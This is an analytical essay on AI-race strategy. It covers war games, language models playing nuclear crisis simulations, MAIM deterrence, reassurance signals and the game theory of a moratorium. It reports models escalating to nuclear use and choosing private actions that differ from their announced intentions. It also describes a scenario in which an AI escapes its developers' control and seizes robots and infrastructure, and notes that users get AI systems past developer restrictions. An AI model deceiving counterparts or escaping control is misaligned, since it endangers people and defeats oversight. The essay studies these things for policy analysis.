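War games include much of the detail that laboratory experiments leave out. The best-known game about an AI race is *Intelligence Rising*, which Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) describe as a strategic simulation for exploring possible futures. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), a game usually has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. The designers also made an online version but find in-person games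 more instructive.

The published account draws on the facilitators' experience running 43 games over four years. Races were destabilising, and teams often reached international agreements that proved fragile. Some teams that fell behind turned to force.

The decline belief seems to explain this, but the players may have had other reasons. They knew that the game would end that afternoon, so they had less reason than a real government to wait to see whether they could catch up. A team with no chance of winning may also attack because that is more interesting than playing on for three more hours. The 43 games also provide only a small sample of wars. If force decided one in ten, the facilitators would have seen it about four times.

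A single game is even weaker evidence. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The team's decision is a result of the exercise, but the higher odds were the moderator's opinion, built into the game, so the exercise is not evidence that export bans provoke invasions.

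Predd and colleagues describe RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants in diagnosing a crisis and working out how the American government should respond. They ran the *Two Moonshots* scenario as a sequence of exercises. In the *Robot Insurgency* scenario, an AI takes control of robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies, and the players' response depended on whom they blamed.

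Suppose officials in A think there is a 40% chance that B caused such an attack and a 60% chance that an AI system escaped its developers' control. A retaliatory strike would then probably hit a country that had done nothing, and B would see it as an unprovoked first strike. B might also expect to be blamed and so attack first. None of the theories of first strikes discussed earlier includes a third party that can start the fight.

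The exercises are more useful for predicting American behaviour than Chinese behaviour, because the participants were advising Washington, so a Chinese analyst may learn more from them than an American one.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes exploratory and teaching games from "analytic" ones, which researchers design like experiments and run many times to test a hypothesis. *Intelligence Rising* and the RAND exercises are closer to exploratory games. An analyst can use them to discover a path to war she hadn't thought of, but not to estimate how likely it is.

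### Language models as players

Language models can play a war game hundreds of times without a break. In the 2024 paper *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, each run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated to some degree, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

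In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three more recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The games were set between two imaginary countries that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

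Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival, then forecast the rival's next move. Next, it announced an intention and privately chose an action that could differ from it. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
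| Reached at least a threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched announced intentions | 72% | 50% | 75% |

At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95% of games. But this category includes every option above a limited nuclear strike on the ladder, and two of those options are only threats, so the share of games in which a side fired a weapon may be lower.

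The figures for all-out war come from three incidents. Gemini chose it once. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear-level action, and one of the occasional accidents Payne had programmed into the simulation escalated it to all-out war. In some footnotes, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself, which contradicts his main text.

None of the models ever chose any of the eight concession options. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but his scoring rules make it much less puzzling. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. A player who made a concession usually moved closer to losing and got nothing in return. The models may well dislike backing down, but it is hard to tell from a game that penalizes it.

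### How the models judged their rivals

The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it about what the other side intended. Payne thinks their assessments of each other were remarkably perceptive, but at least one repeated what the model had been told in its briefing. GPT-5.2 described Gemini as prone to erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. Payne's briefing for one of the two countries already described the enemy leader in almost exactly those words, and GPT-5.2 cited the leader's profile as its source.

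Other assessments went beyond the briefing. Claude judged that one opponent's signals were dishonest but that its determination to hold the territory was real. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept escalating further than it had announced and attributed this to poor self-control. Payne thinks it was deliberate. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its words 84% of the time, but at middle levels they exceeded its stated intentions 70% of the time.

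On average, GPT-5.2's forecasts underestimated how aggressively its rivals would act, Gemini's overestimated it, and Claude's had little bias either way. Payne reports that between 51% and 66% of each model's forecasts were "exact", meaning within 50 points on a scale that runs up to 1,000. This standard is generous at the bottom of the scale, where a formal protest scores 3 and sending troops across the border scores 50, so a forecast of a protest would count as "exact" even if the rival sent troops.

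In the scenario nearest to preemption, each side was told that the other was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Claude noticed that its briefing also described the intelligence as having "significant gaps". It opened by returning its forces to their original positions and eventually won. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. It reasoned that it was running out of time to act and that its rival's repeated warnings were cover for final preparations. According to Gemini's reasoning, its rival was already using nuclear weapons by then, so Gemini had more evidence of danger than Claude did on the first turn.

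Every game in Payne's power-transition scenarios produced talk of closing windows of opportunity. But the scenarios described one side as rising and the other as declining, and Claude justified a threat to destroy cities by quoting an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. The models recognised an argument for preventive war when given one, and people might do the same. The result is not independent support for the theory of preventive war, because it does not show that either models or people would reach the argument unaided.

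*AI as Strategist* reports a similar tendency in informal experiments, which it describes as anecdotal. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could end up trading moves and countermoves that led towards conflict.

### What a deadline did

GPT-5.2's play changed more than any other model's when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against the other models and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its appearances. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and crossed the threshold every time.

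In one of these games, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for mineral deposits that would go to whoever held more territory after 15 turns. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using a nuclear weapon was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited strike and won.

Although GPT-5.2's reasoning sounds desperate and resembles Japan's in 1941, a purely calculating player would have done the same, because the game was about to end and Claude had no turn left in which to retaliate. A deadline makes waiting worse and also makes striking safer, so we can't tell from the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour which of these mattered. To find out, Payne could fix the date on which the losing side's position collapses but let the game continue for another ten turns, which should make a calculating player hesitate because its rival could retaliate.

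Another difficulty he acknowledges is that the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one, for example, defeat meant the destruction of the regime. An experiment that used the same story with and without a deadline would be more convincing.

Sudden escalation was hard to foresee from inside the games. In a crisis over regime survival, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained for 18 turns, then ordered multiple nuclear strikes on the 19th. Gemini had noted that its opponent often failed to carry out threats, and predicted a conventional attack. In another game it wrote that this pattern might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. An analyst could likewise record every warning sign correctly and still make the wrong forecast.

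### A model in place of Beijing

An analyst might want a language model to play a particular rival instead of an imaginary country. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tried this in its Red Kraken exercise, using an agent trained to imitate Beijing. Such an agent could answer thousands of questions about how China might react to an American breakthrough, but it is hard to know whether to believe its answers.

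A model that has read enough official statements will sound like a Chinese official and take the same positions, but that doesn't show it can predict what China would do, because governments hide their most important plans. An agent trained on Japan's public diplomacy in November 1941 would probably have predicted more negotiations.

A developer can't easily test the agent on history either. Any large language model has been trained on accounts of China entering the Korean War, so a correct "prediction" may only be recall. Changing the names and dates helps, unless the model still recognises the story.

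Predictions about events that have not yet happened are a fairer test. The developer could record what the agent expects China to do about an arms sale, a new export control or an American test result, then compare those forecasts with what China does. The agent should also do better than a simple rule, such as always predicting restraint. If China escalates in 4 of 20 such cases, that rule is right 16 times, so an agent that is right 14 times, or 70% of the time, does worse than the rule.

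Predicting these cases well still wouldn't show that the agent can judge the most important question. Someone who predicted restraint from GPT-5.2 on every turn of the regime-survival game would have been right 18 times out of 19 but missed the nuclear attack.

The agent's answers should also change when the rival's motives change. It should accept worse odds if its developers tell it that Beijing expects to be subjugated whatever happens than if they tell it that Beijing sees an easy opportunity. Harsher consequences for attacking should deter the agent more in the second case.

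Evidence suggests that older models would have failed this test. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. But describing the human players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A model that misses such a large difference in character is unlikely to distinguish a calculating Politburo from a desperate one when standing in for leaders.

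Finally, the answer should not depend on which company's model the simulation uses. In Payne's scenario about the credibility of an alliance, the game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat to destroy cities and ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. If two models imitating Beijing disagreed that much, their answers would reflect differences between the models, and an analyst could not use them to learn about China.

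War on the Rocks proposes a scientific programme to calibrate AI players and their games. Until someone has done that work for a particular rival, it is safer to use an agent like Red Kraken's to generate ideas than to estimate probabilities. The agent may suggest a Chinese response that American officials had overlooked, and they can then look for evidence of it elsewhere.

### Where the designs disagree

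Raising the losses from war restrained people much more than it restrained models. High fighting costs almost eliminated some of the preventive wars in the 2022 experiment, while Payne's models kept escalating towards mutual destruction. When one model took nuclear action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Different incentives may explain this, so models are not necessarily more reckless by nature. People in the laboratory paid for a war out of their own earnings, while a model lost some of its forces but could devastate both countries and still win on territory.

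The results on trust also seem to conflict, but mostly because the players trusted each other to do different things. Mutual trust made Abbink and de Haan's players less hostile. Two copies of Claude that rated each other highly credible believed each other's threats, and were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but as players who would hold back, and they never fought a nuclear war.

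A reputation for restraint was dangerous against a different opponent, however. When Claude played GPT-5.2 without a deadline, it escalated partly because it did not expect GPT-5.2 to respond in kind. The preemptive strike game could not have revealed this opportunism, because an attacker in that game always loses money. Payne's game can't isolate fear as a motive, because its rules reward aggression so heavily.

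A single experiment could vary both fear and profit by changing whether the rival can strike and whether an attack earns or loses money. As an invented example, suppose 5% of players attack when they have neither motive, 30% when they have only fear, and 35% when they have only profit. If the effects of the two motives added together, 60% would attack when both are present. If 70% did, the extra ten percentage points would probably come from players who feared the other side's greed.

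That last group matters because real rivals are usually in the fourth situation. Once A's leaders see that they would gain from attacking B, they know that B's leaders may have noticed the same about attacking A.

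## Choosing a response: deter or reassure

A's government can change B's calculation in three main ways. A threat of retaliation raises *K*, what B loses by striking. Protecting the data centres lowers *p*, the chance that a strike works. Reassurance lowers *q*, B's estimate of the chance that A will attack or dominate it. Any of these can also change another quantity in a way that favours a strike, and B's motive determines how much harm that does.

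B strikes when *pqL* exceeds *K*, where *L* is B's loss if A dominates it. In an invented example, a calculating B has good hackers (*p* is 0.6) and moderate fears (*q* is 0.4), and its *L* is 100. A desperate B has worse hackers (*p* is 0.3), but its *q* is 0.8 and its *L* is 200. *K* is 20 for both, so both would strike, since *pqL* is 24 for the calculating B and 48 for the desperate one.

Suppose A threatens them. *K* rises to 40, but the threat also frightens them, so *q* rises to 0.45 for the calculating rival and 0.95 for the desperate one. Suppose instead that A promises to respect B's sovereignty and lets B's inspectors into its data centres. Then *q* falls to 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, but the inspectors learn where the sites are weak, so *p* rises to 0.8 and 0.35.

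| | A does nothing | A threatens | A reassures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating B | Gains 24, pays 20: strikes | Gains 27, pays 40: waits | Gains 24, pays 20: strikes |
| Desperate B | Gains 48, pays 20: strikes | Gains 57, pays 40: strikes | Gains 14, pays 20: waits |

Reassuring a calculating rival reduces its fear but also gives it an easier target, so it has as much reason to strike as before. Threatening a desperate rival confirms its belief that conflict is unavoidable. Deterring the calculating rival and reassuring the desperate one are better choices, but they also carry risks. A calculating rival that hears only threats for years may become desperate, and a desperate rival has strong reason to suspect that a friendly gesture is a trick.

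A can both deter and reassure B. Patell and Guest cite Schelling's point that deterrence needs a credible threat if the adversary attacks and credible restraint if it doesn't. If A could combine the reassurance in the example with a *K* of 40, both rivals would wait. But this requires that B can avoid the punishment by not attacking.

### What MAIM threatens

MAIM, the best-known proposal for deterrence in the AI race, would punish a rival for making progress in AI rather than for attacking. The threat of sabotage covers both bids for dominance and projects that could escape their owner's control, and the attacks would escalate if the rival persisted. Mazarr explains that MAIM is one part of a wider strategy that also includes controlling the spread of advanced chips and staying competitive in AI.

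Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, also suggested ways to make it more stable. States would tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also propose talks to clarify red lines, and advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems research and develop their successors with full autonomy.

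MAIM requires B to be frightened enough to sabotage the project of A, a nuclear-armed rival, when A approaches superintelligence. It also requires B to be calm enough to stop its own project at that stage because A might sabotage it. One government could be both, but fear of losing the race pushes it to race harder as well as to sabotage its rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja also write that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and don't adopt cooperative measures. They mean this as an argument for managing the danger, but an analyst in Beijing who took it for official American thinking would have good reason to raise *q*.

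### The objections to MAIM

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. The deterring state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly, and must have the capability and the will to act. The threatened harm must outweigh the rival's gain, and the rival must respond to costs and benefits.

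Abecassis thinks the red line is the biggest problem. By the time a rival has fully automated its AI research, there may be too little time to react. The rival can also approach the line in small steps, a problem Delaney raised too. Anthropic's 14-day rule keeps new models from working on their successors, which suggests that its models already do some of this work and that the change is gradual.

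Moving the line further back creates other problems. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too, so a rival can't easily forbid one and permit the other. Developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspection. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspection to know when to carry out the threat. A state could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be closer to blackmail.

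He also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. A developer can return to an earlier version of its model, and damage to hardware is likely to be incomplete. Even Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, covert sabotage slowed both sides' AI programmes but halted neither.

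The threat needed to deter a rival depends on what the rival stands to gain. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to B and its project costs 10. If A threatens only to ruin the project, B gives up only if it thinks A has more than a 90% chance of succeeding. If A also threatens wider attacks that would do B another 60 in damage whenever the sabotage succeeds, a chance of about 56% is enough. MIRI's essay calls the first approach deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment. Abecassis expects MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is much more likely to escalate. He would prefer red lines at an earlier and more visible stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, although this would delay some of AI's benefits.

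Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also found the threat unconvincing in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In Mazarr's summary of their case, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. A state could also block its rival's strike if it reached superintelligence first, which gives it a reason to hurry.

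Rehman and colleagues add that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope the attack fails. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories with near paranoia.

### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Governments will misjudge each other's progress with or without MAIM, so the difficulty of observing AI that Arnold described in AI Frontiers isn't an argument against MAIM in particular. They also reject comparisons with nuclear deterrence because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state sabotages a threatening project without waiting to be attacked, and MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

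They say that in most projections, going from automated research to superintelligence takes months or years, not the days or weeks that Abecassis fears. They also don't think a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

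They also think MAIM would be useful against a rival that races anyway. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

Hendrycks and Khoja make a good point about observation, but it doesn't answer the fear of a hair trigger. A state that announces it will attack when its rival reaches some threshold gives the rival a new and specific reason to expect an attack. The power grid is weak evidence, because no state expects to be subjugated if it leaves the grid alone. A frightened government would also harden its data centres and mistrust talks, so these signs are much weaker evidence of hostility than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest.

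MAIM therefore works better against a calculating rival than a desperate one. Its threat gives a state hoping to win the race without heavy losses a reason to slow down, but will be much less persuasive to a state that expects subjugation if it stops.

### What a promise of restraint has to overcome

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure a rival. They define *restraint* as a decision not to threaten another country's survival even if AI gave America the power to do so. They present restraint as good for America, because it would avoid a damaging preventive war, rather than as a favour to its adversaries.

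They ask how well the four kinds of costly signal that CSET describes would prove restraint.

| Signal | When A pays | Does the cost depend on what A does later? | Value as proof of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public promise | Later | Yes, A pays only if it breaks the promise | Some, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk cost, such as money already spent | Now | No | Little |
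| Installment cost, such as yearly upkeep | Later | No | Little |
| Reducible cost, such as assets left with a third party | Now | Yes, A recovers them by keeping the promise | Among the most promising, if large enough |

Sunk and installment costs fail to reassure because an aggressive A would also pay them, since it has more to gain from being trusted. Once A has its advantage, money it has already spent gives it no reason to hold back.

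A formal model in their appendix shows how tying hands could work. Let *V* be what an aggressive A gains by dominating B and *m* the penalty for doing so. Both kinds of A make the promise, so B can't tell from it which kind it faces. But if *m* is at least as large as *V*, B is still safe, because even an aggressive A gains nothing by breaking its word. An aggressive A would refuse to make the promise only in special cases, such as when it would rather fight early than hold an advantage it couldn't use.

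Patell and Guest identify two reasons why B might still not believe the promise. One is the *power-shift problem*: a penalty that looks severe today may mean little to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. If *V* and *m* are both 100 today but A's new wealth makes the penalty feel like 10, the promise no longer binds. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if America seems to benefit, and foreign governments may have lost the power to punish anyone.

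The *type-shift problem* is that A's intentions may change. B might trust A's current president completely and still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change this one. So appointing officials with a record of restraint, as Patell and Guest suggest, helps only a little. Regular diplomacy helps more, because it lets A renew its assurances and find out whether B believes them.

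### Taking the option away

A stronger form of reassurance would make domination impossible. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. A could build AI systems that lack the capabilities needed for domination, or that have them but refuse to use them to dominate, whoever gives the order.

Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Users can already get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. B would need to verify that the systems it knows about are safe and that A has no secret ones, which might mean tracking most of A's computing power. An apparently harmless system could still help invent a weapon that works without it, or build a successor with no restrictions. A guarantee that survived every generation of AI could also make it impossible to correct a mistake.

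They explore three more speculative mechanisms:

- In an escrow, A would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If A broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.
- An *active shield* is a weapon that can fire only after an adversary has attacked. Both sides would have a motive to deceive it about whether an attack had happened.
- Under automatic degradation, a first strike by A would lock or destroy some of A's own key assets. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had a comparable rule, under which UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

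Patell and Guest acknowledge that Washington seems very unlikely to accept anything like this today. Their nearer-term proposals include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how an AI system should behave, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike.

The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI systems could be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. Some reassurances could also backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly adopted strict oversight of weapons designed by AI, Beijing might conclude that the Pentagon was about to acquire such weapons.

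### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

These difficulties are greatest when B is sure that A will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest think that real adversaries will have doubts and that A will then have much less to prove.

Suppose B strikes if it puts the chance of domination above 40%. If B is certain that a decisive advantage is possible and that A will get one, A must persuade B that there is at least a 60% chance A would hold back from dominating it. If B gives each of these two claims a probability of 80%, their combined probability is 64%, and a 37.5% chance of restraint is enough. If B expects to catch up, A's promise of restraint may need to last only a few years.

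Reassurance works best on a rival that is only moderately afraid, though a desperate rival needs it most. A should therefore start before B becomes convinced that conflict is unavoidable, when the measures demand less of A but also seem less urgent. American officials who boast that the winner of the AI race takes everything make their later promises harder to believe.

### Mutual restraint and riding out the danger

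Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, the reverse of MAIM. His wider strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", includes better intelligence on the rival's progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience in the AI industry and in society generally. He accepts that there is too little trust for pledges to work alone.

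He also argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. In his account, the superpowers kept the peace because neither could escape retaliation, not because each threatened to strike first. He therefore wants America to keep enough ways to retaliate that nobody could expect to get away with a surprise attack. In the rule, resilience lowers *p*, the ability to retaliate raises *K*, and the pledge lowers *q*.

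Beijing may find the parts of the plan less consistent. An aggressor would also spend heavily on AI, hide its data centres and study its rival's programme more closely, and Mazarr's pledge would have to outweigh all of that. He relies partly on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually.

Frelinger and Mueller say their "AGI Rideout" strategy is meant to help America avoid disaster whichever way AGI arrives, not to win the race or slow it down. They want America to make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. This requires less of B than MAIM or a mutual pledge does, since B doesn't have to stop its programme or believe a promise. It also does less to remove B's fears, and military countermeasures might increase them.

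### Measures for an uncertain diagnosis

An analyst who can't tell whether B is calculating or desperate should look for measures that help in both cases. Resilience may not be one of them, because it can push a desperate rival towards a worse attack.

Suppose B can choose between covert sabotage, with a *p* of 0.3 and a *K* of 10, and open war, with a *p* of 0.6 and a *K* of 80. A calculating B with *q* at 0.4 and *L* at 100 would gain 2 on balance from sabotage and lose 56 from war. A desperate B with *q* at 0.9 and *L* at 200 would gain 44 from sabotage and 28 from war. Both choose sabotage. If A improves its security enough to cut the *p* of sabotage to 0.05, the calculating B does neither, but the desperate B goes to war.

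Hendrycks and Khoja similarly warn that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging or stealing a rival's work. Resilience is still worth having, but it should also protect against severe attacks, and A should reassure B at the same time. If *q* fell to 0.2, the desperate rival would lose 56 by going to war, so it would stay at peace.

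Hardened and duplicated data centres are expensive, although they protect against accidents and criminals too. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares competition in AI to a marathon in which countries accumulate benefits and try to avoid disasters. The RAND paper suggests a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later with even a modest advantage in resilience. If B's leaders believed this, they would also have less reason to think losing the sprint meant losing everything.

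Incident channels let governments talk quickly when an AI system causes damage and nobody knows who is responsible. In an earlier example, officials in A thought there was a 40% chance that B was behind an attack by an AI system. They would learn almost nothing from a denial by B. But suppose B sent records that A's engineers could check, and that an innocent B would do this 80% of the time and a guilty B 10% of the time. The chance that B was responsible would then fall to about 8%. However, the records would reveal something about B's own systems, and a dishonest government could use the channel to stall.

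On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced an AI incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, September 2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the name. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China may just have disliked an American slogan, or its officials may not see superintelligence as the main issue.

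The next exchange was due by November. The September announcements don't show that it took place, and an analyst shouldn't count the channel as a working safeguard until the two governments have used it. But setting up a channel takes very little effort, even if it goes unused, and doesn't require the governments to trust each other.

Verification offers more because it can show B that A isn't preparing a breakthrough, which reduces fear and makes cheating harder for an opportunist. It is also riskier, because inspectors may learn trade secrets or find out which sites to attack. One proposal in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, based on the view that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. But a general-purpose system can switch between them without any change an inspector could see.

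### Could both sides choose to stop?

If both countries stopped trying to build superintelligence, neither would have to fear the other's success. Critics of such a moratorium usually say that each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a game-theoretic model to argue that this isn't always true.

In their model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while pausing carries none but slows development. The result depends on the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage over the loser, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, and *C*, the harm from losing control on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. *C* can be greater than 1 because the harm from losing control might far exceed the benefit of winning.

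The model produces four possible situations. Both states race when *C* is low and pause when it is very high. In between, two evenly matched states may each want to pause if the other does but race if the other races. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other sees a chance to overtake it and races.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause, but a state that races alone wins 80% of the time. A safe loss is worth 0. If the rival pauses, a state gets 0.5 by pausing and 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) by racing, so pausing is better when *C* is above 1.5. If the rival races, pausing is better only when *C* is above 7.5.

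| Risk from racing | Value of a safe loss | Both may pause if *C* is above | Each pauses whatever the other does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 15% | 0.3 | 0.75 | 4.95 |
| 5% | 0 | 6.5 | 27.5 |

The second row matches the full model, in which a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier. Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence favours a pause.

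In Tan's suicide region, the danger is the same whatever a state does. But here, a state that pauses alone still wins safely 20% of the time, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12%. This small difference eventually makes pausing worthwhile. If the racing state always won, pausing alone would not lower the risk and would never be worthwhile.

The case for a moratorium is sensitive to the 15% figure, as the last row shows. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, but they acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain and that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence.

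They accept that room for a moratorium seems limited now, but argue that it is growing because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Much of their evidence comes from expert statements and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But polls of Americans are weak evidence of what Xi or his advisers think, and a pause requires both governments to put *C* high enough.

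The model also assumes that each state can tell whether the other has paused. Roussel and colleagues say that self-interest is necessary for a moratorium but may not be sufficient, partly because there may be no way to verify it. States in the model can only race or pause. A real government that caught its rival cheating could also sabotage the rival's project, so even a moratorium both sides wanted would need an agreed response to suspected violations.
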